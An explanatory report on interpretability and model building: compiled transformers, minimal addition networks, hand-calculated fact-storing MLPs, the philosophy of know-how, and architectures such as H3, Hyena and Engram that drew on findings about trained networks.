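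In principle, this approach covers a very wide range of tasks. In 2023 Angeliki Giannou and colleagues described weights for a 13-layer transformer that acts as a simple general-purpose computer when its output is repeatedly fed back in. The user supplies the program as part of the input. But somebody who knows how to do the task still has to write that program, as they do for RASP, so a compiled transformer is a symbolic system in another form. The compiler handles only the encoding and the reader.

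Compiled weights are also much tidier than trained ones. Tracr keeps each variable separate, whereas trained networks commonly store variables in superposition. So someone can write a compiled network that sorts a list without understanding how a trained network sorts one.

### The smallest adder

In 2026 Dimitris Papailiopoulos started a public contest to make the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. He had given the same task to two AI coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, which trained transformers with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. Other people soon found much smaller solutions.

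An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. It has to contain an attention layer and write its answer one digit at a time, and the surrounding code can't include anything specific to addition. The contest ranks hand-set and trained networks separately:

| Rank | Parameters, hand-set | Parameters, trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 62 |
| 2 | 12 | 67 |
| 3 | 20 | 83 |

All six of these entries got every test sum right. A hand-set adder typically uses attention to line up the digits and an MLP layer to handle their sum and the carry. The maker of one such network recalls in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* that knowing how transformers work suggested the design, and that attention seemed the obvious way to accumulate values. The maker therefore guessed before starting that 100 parameters or fewer would be enough.

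*181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* describes an especially simple method, which replaces attention with a fixed weighted sum over neighbouring digits. To add 478 and 356, first add each column separately, which gives 7, 12 and 14. The hundreds digit then comes from

7 + 0.1 × 12 + 0.01 × 14 = 8.34

The whole part is 8, and the full answer is 834. With only three weights, the method fails when a carry has to travel too far. In 5,555 + 4,445, the columns add up to 9, 9, 9 and 10, and the thousands column gives 9 + 0.9 + 0.09 = 9.99. The network would write 9 there, though the carry from the last column should turn it into 10. Such cases are rare, so the method would still get about 99.5% of random sums right.

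By this reasoning, about ten parameters should be enough, but according to the page, training has trouble finding weights in the ratio 0.01 to 0.1 to 1. Papailiopoulos similarly says that the hand-set entries are smaller because gradient descent doesn't have to be able to find them.

The figure of 10 makes the hand-set networks look simpler than they are. Under the rules, a number that appears in several places counts once, and fixed position codes don't count. Much of the builder's knowledge is therefore in the arrangement of the weights and the choice of which ones are equal or zero. *TinyAdder* gets down to nine parameters this way, and its author admits to "pushing the rules". The trained entries also depend on human design. The one with 62 parameters uses a formula that places the digits along an arc, and training only has to find the formula's three numbers.

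A second contest, described in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, is only for trained networks. The task in both contests is addition, which people already understood completely. Children learn a method for it at school, so nobody had to study a trained network to find one.

### Calculating a layer that stores facts

Arbitrary facts have no method like carrying that could be built in. Nanda and colleagues tried to work out how Pythia 2.8B matches athletes to sports and largely gave up. Dugan and colleagues, and Garcia, Liu and colleagues in *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), instead calculated the weights of a new MLP that stores a given list of facts.

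In both cases, the builder starts with a key for each question, a value for each possible answer and a list that pairs keys with values, then calculates weights that make one MLP give the right value the highest score.

The design by Dugan and colleagues has an encoder, which turns each key into a short code for its answer, and a decoder, which expands the code to full length:

1. For each answer, find the output that gives it the largest lead over its closest rival.
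2. Multiply each of these outputs by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, which is the answer's code. Random matrices roughly preserve the dot products between vectors, so the right answer still wins if the code is long enough. The necessary length grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers, though it also increases when some value vectors are hard to tell apart.
3. Calculate an encoder that turns every key into the code for its answer.
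4. For the decoder, use the same random matrix in the opposite direction.

The encoder does most of the work. It is a gated layer, which multiplies the input by two matrices, G and A, applies a function to the first result, and then multiplies the two results together unit by unit. A special case shows how it can look up a fact. Suppose that a layer has to store the made-up fares between three cities:

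| From | To city 1 | To city 2 | To city 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City 1 | – | 5 | 7 |
| City 2 | 4 | – | 9 |
| City 3 | 6 | 8 | – |

The key for a trip has a 1 for the city of departure and a −1 for the destination, so the key for a trip from city 1 to city 2 is (1, −1, 0). Let G leave the key as it is, and let the function turn negative numbers into zero. The gate is then (1, 0, 0), which lets through only the row for city 1. Let A be the fare table with every fare negated and zeros on the diagonal. Its first row is (0, −5, −7), whose product with the key is 5, the correct fare.

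In this case, anyone can read the facts in A. With most keys, though, the gates let through a mixture of units. The builder fills G with random numbers and leaves it fixed, so the encoder's output depends linearly on A. Each fact then gives one linear equation for each number in the code, and a computer solves the equations for A. The resulting weights look as hard to read as trained ones, even though the builder knows exactly how they were computed.

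The number of parameters grows with the number of facts times the length of the code. When the value vectors are well spread out, this matches the growth rate of the theoretical minimum. But the calculated MLPs needed about 20 times as many parameters as trained ones to store the same facts. When Dugan and colleagues kept the encoder and decoder but trained each one, the gap shrank to about four times. The encoder–decoder design is therefore nearly good enough to explain how trained MLPs store so much, but this doesn't establish that they use this design.

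### Squaring the overlaps

The method of Garcia and colleagues is closer to the linear associative memory that stored three capitals. It calculates

MLP(x) = B(Ax ⊙ Gx)

where ⊙ means multiplying the two lists number by number. A and G are random. To get B, the builder expands each key k into Ak ⊙ Gk and stores the facts by the same rule as in that memory, with the expanded keys in place of the originals.

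The expansion helps because it roughly squares the overlap between two keys. An overlap of 0.03 becomes about 0.0009, so most of the interference disappears. If the squaring were exact, the overlap between Kenya and Peru in the memory of three capitals would fall from 0.8 to 0.64. Nairobi's lead over Lima, previously the smallest in that memory, would rise from 0.4 to 0.72.

For evenly spread keys and values, Garcia and colleagues proved that the smallest lead is at least about

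1 − C√(F log F / (hd))

where F is the number of facts, h the number of hidden units, d the length of the vectors and C a constant. To keep the lead positive, hd has to grow in proportion to F log F, which is again the best possible rate. They also made a more efficient version, in which the computer chooses A and G to suit the particular keys and values by solving least-squares problems.

| Layer | Parameters, compared with a trained MLP that stores the same facts |
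|---|---|
| Dugan and colleagues, fully calculated | about 20 times |
| Dugan and colleagues, with both halves trained | about 4 times |
| Garcia and colleagues, best calculated version | 6 to 10 times |
| The same version inside a transformer | at most 3 times |

Each team compared its layers with a different type of trained MLP, and that difference may account for some of the improvement from 20 to between 6 and 10.

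Garcia and colleagues also proved that any MLP of this general form is exactly an associative memory, once its hidden units have been rescaled to remove their correlations. The stored values in the proof are the outputs that the MLP already gives for some set of inputs, and almost any set works if it is large and varied enough. We therefore can't use the theorem to identify which facts a trained MLP stores.

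### What the rest of the transformer had to learn

An MLP that stores facts also needs something to send it the right key. Both teams tested this with a single-layer transformer. The input is a string of meaningless symbols containing one key, such as "\* % & # A & % \*", and the transformer has to output the value for A.

Dugan and colleagues calculated only the MLP's weights. The vectors for the symbols were random and stayed fixed, and training set the attention weights that find the key. To make this work, they had to change the usual design by removing the connections that carry information around a layer, and by fixing other attention weights so that attention could pass a key along but had little opportunity to store facts itself.

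They then replaced the MLP with one that held a different set of facts, without further training. The transformer gave more than 99% of the new answers correctly, so it must have been looking them up in the MLP. When Garcia and colleagues skipped this check and only required the right answers for the facts used in training, transformers with the same size of MLP appeared to store two to eight times as many facts, probably because the attention weights had learned some of them.

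A layer that stores more facts can be harder for the rest of the transformer to use. Dugan and colleagues measured this with trained MLPs. They defined capacity as the share of facts that an MLP gets right by itself, and usability as the share of those facts that the transformer can retrieve. Rescaling the keys and values so that they spread evenly in all directions raised capacity but lowered usability. The less usable MLPs also tended to be more sensitive, meaning that a small change in the key could cause a large change in the output.

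Dugan and colleagues suspected that sensitive MLPs make it harder to train the attention layer. Garcia and colleagues instead blamed noise, because attention always mixes a little of the surrounding symbols in with the key. In one experiment, they trained the attention layer, froze it, and then inserted MLPs of different widths. An MLP stores a fact as soon as the right answer has any lead over the other answers, but the transformer became accurate only when that lead was well above zero. Since the attention layer was no longer learning, difficulty in training it can't explain this result, though it might contribute in other cases.

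Whether a store of facts is useful depends partly on the network that reads it. An engineer who knew only how to make an MLP return the right answers for exact keys could pack in too many facts and build a layer that a transformer can't use.

### Replacing all the facts at once

If a transformer keeps its facts in one removable layer, an engineer can change them by swapping the layer. Garcia and colleagues tried this with 16,384 pairs of books and authors in sentences such as "The author of *1984* is George Orwell." They gave 1,638 of the books new authors, made an MLP for the complete revised list, and put it in place of the old one. They compared this with ROME, AlphaEdit and MEMIT, a relative of ROME that writes many facts at once:

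| Method | Changed facts right | Other facts still right | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the MLP | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 48.2% | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| MEMIT | 0.4% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| ROME | 83.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The combined score also includes questions with different wording. Replacing the MLP made the transformer only slightly worse at predicting the other words in the sentences.

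The MLPs in this table were trained. Garcia and colleagues repeated the test with MLPs whose weights were calculated instead. These had to be twice as wide, but the score stayed above 98%, compared with 84.7% for the best editing method. Dugan and colleagues had earlier reported a similar advantage, but only with trained MLPs.

The comparison is a little unfair to the editing methods, which were designed for large language models and have to work on a layer that is already full. Replacing the MLP avoids the problem of overlapping facts because the engineer starts again from a complete list. It doesn't require reading anything in the old layer, so it isn't an item copy. It also worked because the transformer's designers had put all the facts in one place. The rest of the transformer included a small extra component for ordinary words and a switch that controlled how much each part contributed,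 both of which were trained.

Nobody has a complete list of what an MLP layer in a large language model stores. Garcia and colleagues took one step towards such models by recording 500,000 pairs of inputs and outputs from a middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. They then built MLPs that could match up to 16,384 of these inputs with the right outputs at least 98% of the time, and the MLP size needed grew as predicted. But they tested those MLPs only alone and in a single transformer layer, not in Qwen3. They also left questions that require chaining two facts, such as which river runs near a relocated Space Needle, for later work on deeper networks.

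### "Nobody could write it by hand"

People who think large language models are still a mystery sometimes argue that nobody could write by hand the algorithms these models have learned. On this view, researchers don't yet know how the models work, however much they have published about what is inside them.

One reply is that the test is too demanding, because only someone with complete knowledge can pass it, so it doesn't measure partial knowledge. A person can know a computer game well enough to edit its saved files and still be unable to program it. Neuroscientists know a lot about brains but can't build one.

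This reply is right about the word "nothing", but the test is still useful because building something is a good way to find out whether an explanation is complete, as the curve detectors showed. Researchers can also apply the test to one part of a model at a time. They have passed it for addition modulo p and come fairly close for the curve detectors, but they haven't passed it for the athletes in Pythia 2.8B. An engineer could calculate a new layer that gives the same answers, but this wouldn't explain how the original weights produce them.

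The test combines two difficulties that compilers and fact-storing MLPs help separate. One is turning a known method or list into weights. People can now do this for any short RASP program and for thousands of arbitrary facts, and how large the network must be is mainly a question of efficiency. The calculated layer for 16,384 books has 786,432 weights. GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, has about 2,000 times as many parameters, but a builder with enough facts and computing power could make many more of these layers.

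The other difficulty is knowing what to write. Nobody has written a program that summarises a letter or detects sarcasm in a joke as well as a language model does, so there is nothing for Tracr to compile. Replacing a trained model one part at a time would avoid writing the whole program at once, but each replacement has to work with the vectors that the neighbouring layers already use. Small errors would also add up. If a model had 100 parts, and each hand-built replacement independently preserved 99% of the right answers, only about 37% would remain after all 100 replacements.

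## Building a system that knows by training it

Many people can train a language model, though none of them could write an equivalent program by hand. They choose the data, the architecture (the arrangement of the layers), the loss and the optimiser (the rule for turning gradients into changes to the weights). They don't need to know beforehand how the model will encode knowledge, and most never learn how it does.

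The builders of a system may not need to know much about its subject either. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes 32 networks that Weyn and colleagues trained in 2021 to forecast the weather. The networks received weather data from two earlier times and some information about terrain and sunlight. Their forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, though the builders had used almost no scientific knowledge about the weather. Some later networks did better than the traditional models.

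So a person can build a system that knows things without being able to read its weights. This doesn't refute the claim that being able to read the weights is enough to build such a system, because that claim doesn't say reading is necessary. But these builders rely on a different kind of knowledge, which someone who could read the weights might not have.

### A few screens of code

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students can understand this code after taking a course. The trained network has millions of weights, and even people who can inspect all of them can't say how it tells a cat from a dog.

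Lillicrap and Kording think a description has to be compact to give people a meaningful understanding. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a short set of rules for judging positions in go, and a player who has learned a few good rules can still improve a lot by learning more. Everyday knowledge is also hard to compress. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. None of these facts follows from the others, so a system that knows them has to store each one. Lillicrap and Kording therefore doubt that any description of a system with human abilities could be both short enough to communicate and complete enough to work. They recommend that neuroscientists study how the brain learns instead of trying to describe everything it has learned.

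The argument is a good reason to expect a complete description to be long. But as with the athletes and their sports, the facts are hard to read mainly because they share weights, not because there are so many.

Lillicrap and Kording accept that people may one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. They say it would let programmers construct powerful networks directly, without training. This is close to saying that understanding how a system stores knowledge tells us how to build one that knows. But by their own argument, such a language could replace the optimiser, while programmers would still need the facts the network is meant to know, such as those about balloons.

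They also claim that an architecture and its weights are of little use except for the exact task the network performs. That was reasonable for the image classifiers of 2019. Language models have weakened the claim, since people now get them to do new tasks by describing those tasks in a prompt, without knowing how the models were trained.

### Counting the bits

The programmer Andrej Karpathy has published training programs that are short enough to compare with the models they produce. His nanochat program trains a simple chatbot. According to Willison (2025), it has around 8,000 lines of code and trains a model with about 561 million parameters on about 24 GB of text. This takes four hours on rented computers and costs around $100. His microgpt program fits the whole method into about 200 lines without extra software libraries. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) quotes him as saying that everything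 larger programs add is "just efficiency."

| | Size | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| microgpt's code | 200 lines of about 50 characters | 80,000 |
| nanochat's code | about 334,000 characters | 2.7 million |
| nanochat's main training text, as compressed files | 24 GB | 192 billion |
| The same text, compressed with the trained model | about 50 billion characters | about 40 billion |
| nanochat's weights, at 16 bits each | 561 million weights | 9 billion |
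| What the weights can usefully hold, at 1 to 3.6 bits each | 561 million weights | 0.6 to 2 billion |

The fourth row is a better measure of the information in the text than the third. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a character to which the model assigns a high probability takes few bits to record. Compressing the text with the trained nanochat model takes about 0.8 bits per character, or 40 billion bits for 50 billion characters.

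The code, the data and the random numbers used in training determine the weights. The random numbers contain no information about the world. The code can contribute at most 2.7 million bits, which is under 0.5% of the lowest estimate of what the weights can hold. Nearly everything the model knows must therefore come from the data.

That estimate may be too high for nanochat, because it comes from models that saw each fact about 100 times. Even if the weights held only a tenth as much, the code would still account for at most 5%. nanochat also uses large software libraries that the table leaves out. These mainly speed up the calculations, since microgpt trains a model of the same general type without them.

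A bit of code usually matters much more than a bit of data. Deleting one page from the training text would make hardly any difference, but changing a plus sign to a minus in the optimiser could stop the model from learning anything.

Go is different because KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself rather than from human games. In principle, such a training program and its random numbers fully determine a network that plays well. The program is a short description of that network, but it can't be used to judge a position until someone has run it for a very long time. Lillicrap and Kording treat go and balloons as examples of the same problem. However, a builder can calculate knowledge of go from the rules, as with chess endgame tables, but not the fact that clowns hold balloons.

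### What the weights reveal about training

A complete reading of a trained network would reveal part of the recipe, especially the architecture. A weight file normally lists each matrix and its size, so anyone can count the layers. Some choices don't affect the sizes, such as whether a layer divides 768 query numbers among 6 attention heads or 12. But the model will usually produce nonsense with the wrong number of heads, so someone can find the right one by trying both.

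The loss is harder to recover, because different losses can produce the same network. Suppose that it rains on 70% of days like today, and a network gives the probability of rain as q. Its average loss on such days could be either of these:

- Squared error: 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q²
- Cross-entropy: −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

Both formulas are smallest when q = 0.7, so a network that gives this answer could have been trained with either one. This doesn't matter much to a builder, who could use either.

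The weights may contain no trace of the optimiser. If a network has one weight and its loss is (w − 3)², gradient descent ends at w = 3 from any starting point, provided the steps aren't too large. Someone who sees only the final weight can't tell where it started or how it got there. Large networks have many sets of weights that give a low loss, and the optimiser affects which one they reach, so it can leave some traces. Unusually small weights might suggest a penalty on large ones, but someone who had never heard of gradient descent wouldn't learn it from them.

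Researchers have recovered some training data from weights. In 2022 Niv Haim and colleagues studied small networks that had learned to tell vehicles from animals using a few hundred photographs. In theory, if such a network trains for long enough, the direction of its weights approaches one that satisfies

θ = Σ λᵢyᵢ∇f(θ; xᵢ)

Here θ is the list of weights, xᵢ is a photograph, and yᵢ is 1 or −1 depending on its class. ∇f is how fast the network's output changes with each weight, and λᵢ is zero except for photographs near the boundary between the classes. Haim and colleagues searched for pictures that nearly satisfied the equation, and some clearly matched the original photographs. But the equation holds only for certain losses and ways of training, so they had to know something about how the network was trained before they could recover the data.

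They also used very few photographs. nanochat's weights can hold at most about 2 billion bits, or 5% of the 40 billion in its training text, so nobody could recover most of that text from them. But a builder who already knew how to train a network could write out whatever facts they had managed to read from the weights and train a new network on those instead of the original text.

Language models are a partial exception, because their training text includes textbooks and code about machine learning. A complete interpretation of a large model's weights would probably include an explanation of gradient descent. Papailiopoulos's coding tools had enough of this knowledge to train their own adders. But the knowledge comes from the training text. Gradient descent also produced the weights of a go network, and they contain nothing similar.

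### Readable forms that are hard to find

If researchers translated a whole network into a readable program, they would show that such a program exists. But people might never have found it without training the network first.

Decision trees show the difference. A decision tree asks a series of questions and gives an answer at the end of each branch. Anyone can turn a network into a tree if its units replace negative values with zero, as in this one with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden units:

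output = 2 × max(0, x − 3) + max(0, y − 5)

| Is x above 3? | Is y above 5? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | 2x − 6 |
| No | Yes | y − 5 |
| Yes | Yes | 2x + y − 11 |

The tree always gives the same output as the network. But each extra unit can double the number of branches, so a network with 300 hidden units could need up to 2³⁰⁰ branches, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No one could read a tree that large, and no learning method could build it one branch at a time.

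Even a tiny decision tree can be hard to find. Suppose that patients have 22 yes-or-no test results, each positive half the time and independent of the others. A patient has a certain disease if exactly one of the first two results is positive. A tree that checks result 1 and then result 2 gets every case right. But the usual way to learn a tree is to choose one question at a time, picking the one that best separates sick patients from healthy ones. Whichever result is chosen first, half the patients in each group are sick, so the method will probably start with one of the 20 irrelevant results. A small neural network can learn the rule from enough examples because it adjusts its weights for all the results together. Someone who worked out the rule from the network could then quickly write the tree.

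Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton tried something similar with handwritten digits in 2017. They used "soft" trees, which send each image down every branch with different weights. A tree trained on the correct labels got about 94.5% of test images right. A tree of the same type trained on a neural network's predictions got about 96.8%, though the network itself got 99.2%.

Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes a study of patients with pneumonia in which neural networks outperformed readable decision trees learned directly from the data. In 2015, however, Rich Caruana and colleagues published a readable model that predicted pneumonia deaths about as well as much less readable methods. It adds up separate contributions from a patient's characteristics and from some pairs of them. Doctors could see from the model that asthma seemed to lower a patient's risk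 of dying. The likely reason was that hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, so doctors could learn something from this strange result about where the data had come from.

Some people think programmers could have found readable systems without neural networks if they had kept trying. They argue that gradient descent has no understanding of the subject, so a person who does understand it should need fewer attempts. Chess gives this view some support. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, was far better than any human when it judged positions with a formula that people had written and tuned. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network, which made it stronger still, and in 2023 they removed the old formula. Programmers also tried for decades to write a superhuman go program without neural networks, but they never got close to the best human players.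 Nobody can say how far they would have got with another fifty years, and learning to read a trained go network wouldn't tell us.

### Knowing how to follow a recipe

Someone with little knowledge of machine learning can rent the computers, start nanochat's training script and have a working chatbot four hours later. It isn't obvious that this person knows how to build a system that knows.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that knowing how to do something isn't a matter of knowing truths. No list of facts would turn a stupid chess player into a clever one. A person can consult a truth well or badly, so if every intelligent act required consulting a truth first, they would have to consult another truth before that, and so on without end. On one common reading of Ryle, knowing how is an ability.

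Williamson and Stanley (2001) argued in *Knowing how* that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of truths. In the simplest version of their view, a person knows how to do something if they know that some particular way is a way for them to do it. The person running nanochat easily meets this condition, because they know that running the script is a way for them to make a chatbot.

But the simple version counts too many people as knowing how to do something. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, an instructor points to a swimmer and says, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The learner now knows something true about how to swim but may still be unable to do it. Many defenders of the view therefore add that the person must think of the method in a practical way. Carlotta Pavese compares this to having a computer program, which breaks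 a task into steps that the system can carry out. nanochat is literally such a program, but the computer carries out nearly all of its steps, and the person only has to start it.

Being able to do something isn't enough for knowing how to do it either. The encyclopedia describes Susie, who tries to annoy Joe by smoking. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but he hates the way she unconsciously taps on her cigarette packet. She can annoy him whenever she tries, but she doesn't know how to. AI engineers have also sometimes been wrong about why their methods work. In 2015, Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. They thought it helped by keeping the inputs to each layer from shifting, but a 2018 study found little support for this explanation. Unlike Susie, though, they knew which step was producing the result.

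The best evidence of know-how is what people do when a recipe fails. If a network stops learning, an experienced engineer can look at the distribution of its activations and gradients, work out that the steps are too large, and fix the problem. Lillicrap and Kording mention such checks, and add that they don't explain what the network computes. An engineer who can do this, and can change the recipe for a new task, knows how to build a system that knows on either philosophical view. Someone who can only start the script knows how to make that one chatbot, and depends on Karpathy for the rest. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, describes skill and rationality as two demands on a theory of know-how that are hard to satisfy together. Training can involve both, since engineers can reason about why a network fails, but some choose settings by feel and can't explain why their choices work.

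Perhaps no single person knows every step in making a large model. Teams of engineers divide up the work, just as two people can make a risotto together even if only one of them knows how to season it.

Training from raw text also meets Dretske's standard for a recipe, because neither the text nor the untrained network already has the ability the recipe is meant to create. nanochat doesn't fully meet this standard, because after the main text it trains on another 568,000 examples, of which 460,000 come from SmolTalk, a collection of conversations written largely by other language models.

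### Grown or crafted

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that people grow modern AI systems instead of crafting them. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, as an example of a crafted system. According to the page, Deep Blue's engineers could have explained exactly what every number in the program meant.

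The page compares this with a demonstration by Transluce, a research lab. A small language model had wrongly answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The researchers found strong activations associated with dates, Bible verses and the attacks of 11 September. 9.11 comes after 9.9 when the numbers are read as dates or verses. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the work but thought the same mistake would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program.

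The contrast is useful, but Deep Blue's engineers didn't write all of its knowledge by hand. Some of it was in endgame tables that a computer had calculated, so the engineers could know what an entry meant without knowing why it was true.

Gyges makes a similar distinction in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* People understand the matrices, gradient descent and the objective, because somebody had to write them down, but they don't understand most of what training puts into the matrices: "We are reverse engineering things we have made." One of Gyges's examples is a language model that adds numbers by representing them as positions on a circle or helix, but when asked how it got the answer, describes carrying digits, the method taught at school.

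Gyges also predicts that more advanced systems will be harder to explain, and that a perfectly efficient one might have no explanation shorter than itself. This doesn't always hold for small networks. Gromov's trained networks are more compact than his hand-written ones, but his formula still describes the trained ones well.

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, reject the idea that nobody understands neural networks. They argue that we know the structure of these networks "because we designed and built them", and that we know what they are for and what function they are meant to approximate. In their view, being unable to predict everything a network does doesn't make it mysterious, since the same is true of pendulums and databases. They think some people use the word "understanding" to make AI seem mysterious and help sell it.

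The parts of a trained network that people designed aren't mysterious, but a description of the task and the arithmetic leaves out the method the network uses. The neuroscientist David Marr treated the method as a separate level of explanation, between the problem a system solves and the physical machinery that solves it.

Suppose someone trains two of Gromov's networks with the same code on the same half of the possible sums, but stops one early. Both get all of those sums right. The one stopped early has memorised them, while the other has learned to add with cosines. Guest and colleagues' description fits both networks equally well, but the one stopped early will fail on most of the sums it wasn't trained on.

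## How findings about stored knowledge have changed later designs

Engineers can train a system that knows things without examining its weights. A weaker version of the inference is that understanding how trained networks store and find information might help them choose a better architecture, even if that understanding isn't enough to build a system that knows. To support this, we need cases in which designers used such a finding and their system outperformed a comparable one designed without it.

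### Recalling earlier text

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in a text. If "Mrs Okafor" appears in a story and "Mrs" appears again later, an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely to come next. First, a head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came before it, so the position of "Okafor" carries the information that "Mrs" preceded it. The induction head then attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current one and copies the token there. Olsson and colleagues argued that such heads account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from its prompt.

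This finding concerns text held briefly in the activations, not facts stored in the weights. In this report's notation, it is about R more than E.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used it to improve a different type of network, the state space model. Attention compares every position with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes four times the work. A state space model reads the text in order and updates a running state x:

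xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ
yᵢ = Cxᵢ + Duᵢ

Here u is the input, y is the output, and A, B, C and D are learned during training. The amount of computation grows nearly in proportion to the length of the text, but these models were worse than transformers at language.

To find out why, Fu and colleagues used two small tasks related to induction heads. In one, the model must recall the token that followed a special marker. In the other, associative recall, it might see "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and have to answer "2", which is seven places back. If the last letter were c, the answer would be "4", five places back. In a plain state space layer, an input from j steps ago contributes CAʲBu, which depends on how far back it is but not on the letter before it. Other parts of the network can make up for some of this, but not all.

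Their new layer, H3, contains two state space models. The first remembers the last few tokens, and the second can hold a value for the rest of the text. Multiplying their outputs by signals from other tokens lets the layer compare tokens. This is how it could handle the letter a:

| Token | a | 2 | c | 4 | b | 3 | d | 1 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the previous token "a"? | – | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
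| Value in memory | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Is this token "a"? | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Output | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | **2** |

Fu and colleagues worked out weights by hand that make an H3 layer do this, but they trained the models they tested in the usual way. The last column below gives the perplexity on web text of larger models, with about 125 million parameters each. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

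| Model | Recall after a marker | Associative recall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – |
| S4D (state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap. A version with two ordinary attention layers reached 19.6, better than the transformer. But Gated State Spaces with two attention layers reached 19.8, so the attention layers account for most of that last improvement.

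Fu and colleagues credit Olsson and colleagues for the link between these tasks and language. But they took associative recall itself from a 2016 paper, and *Zoology* (2023) traces research on it back to 1969. The study of induction heads gave Fu and colleagues a reason to think that this old toy problem mattered for real text.

### Harder versions of the same test

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, describe their test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. They made one of these tasks, associative recall, much harder. H3 had been nearly perfect on sequences of 20 tokens, but it was right only 0.6% of the time on sequences of 131,000. Their own layer, Hyena, scored 97.2%.

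Hyena alternates two operations. One is a long convolution, which takes a weighted sum over all the earlier positions. The other multiplies the result by a signal computed from the input:

zₙ₊₁(t) = xₙ(t) · (hₙ ∗ zₙ)(t)

A small network generates the convolution's weights, so the layer can cover a longer text without more parameters. Poli and colleagues had identified this ability as one of the properties that make attention work well. Two others were that the operation depends on the input and that any two positions can affect each other.

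"Hyena Hierarchy" compared Hyena with a transformer of the same size, 355 million parameters, after training both on 15 billion tokens. Hyena's perplexity was 9.2 and the transformer's was 9.1, but Hyena needed about 18% less computation.

Models that did better on the small tasks also tended to do better on real text. This is the best evidence that the tasks were useful, because it means designers can reject a poor layer before training a full language model. But the pattern doesn't hold for every version of the tasks. A small transformer scored only 32% on recall over 30,000 tokens, yet transformers were still the best language models.

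The survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) concludes that the main remaining limitation of models like H3 was applying the same fixed rule to every token. Albert Gu and Tri Dao's Mamba (2023) removed this limitation by letting the rule depend on the current token. One of its tests was again an induction-head task.

### Lookup memories

The other case starts from Geva and colleagues' 2021 proposal that MLP layers store facts as keys and values. If a network has to form something like a lookup table from ordinary layers, it might do better with a real one. Several research groups have since added lookup tables to their models, though the idea of doing so predates the 2021 proposal.

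*Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019), from Facebook's AI researchers, had already described a layer that compares a query with a huge set of keys and retrieves the values of the best matches. To make the search fast, the layer splits the query and each key into halves. A key's score is then the sum of two parts:

q · k = q₁ · k₁ + q₂ · k₂

Each key joins one of 1,000 first halves to one of 1,000 second halves, which makes a million keys. The best key must combine the best first half with the best second half, so the layer can find it with 2,000 comparisons, one for each half, instead of a million. A 12-layer transformer with one such memory outperformed a 24-layer transformer and ran twice as fast.

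In *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024), Berges, Oğuz and colleagues at Meta developed this approach with up to 128 billion memory parameters. Their models outperformed ordinary ones that used more than twice as much computation. They also beat mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many alternative MLPs, when both had the same number of parameters and used the same amount of computation. The gains were largest on factual questions, as one would expect if the memory stores facts. But the paper's abstract presents the memory as a way to store information with little computation and doesn't mention studies of trained networks. Since the work builds on the 2019 design, there is little reason to credit those studies with this result.

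### Engram

A finding about trained networks played a clearer part in the design of Engram, which Cheng, Tian and colleagues at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek describe in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026). They start from an experiment in which Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues translated a model's internal vectors into words. When the model read "Diana, Princess of Wales", its vector for "Wales" stood for a country in the first three layers, a royal title in the next two, and Diana only at layer 6.

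Cheng and colleagues saw this as a waste of layers, because the phrase nearly always means the same person. Engram looks the phrase up instead:

1. It merges different written forms of a token, such as "Apple" and "apple".
2. At each position, it takes the last two tokens and the last three. A hash function turns each of these short phrases into row numbers in eight tables.
3. It fetches the vectors in those rows and joins them together. Two phrases may share a row in one table, but they are unlikely to share rows in all eight.
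4. It compares the result with the model's current vector and multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1, depending on how well they match. In a text about chocolate bars, this could weaken an entry for the Milky Way that describes the galaxy.
5. It adds the result to the vector that runs through the model.

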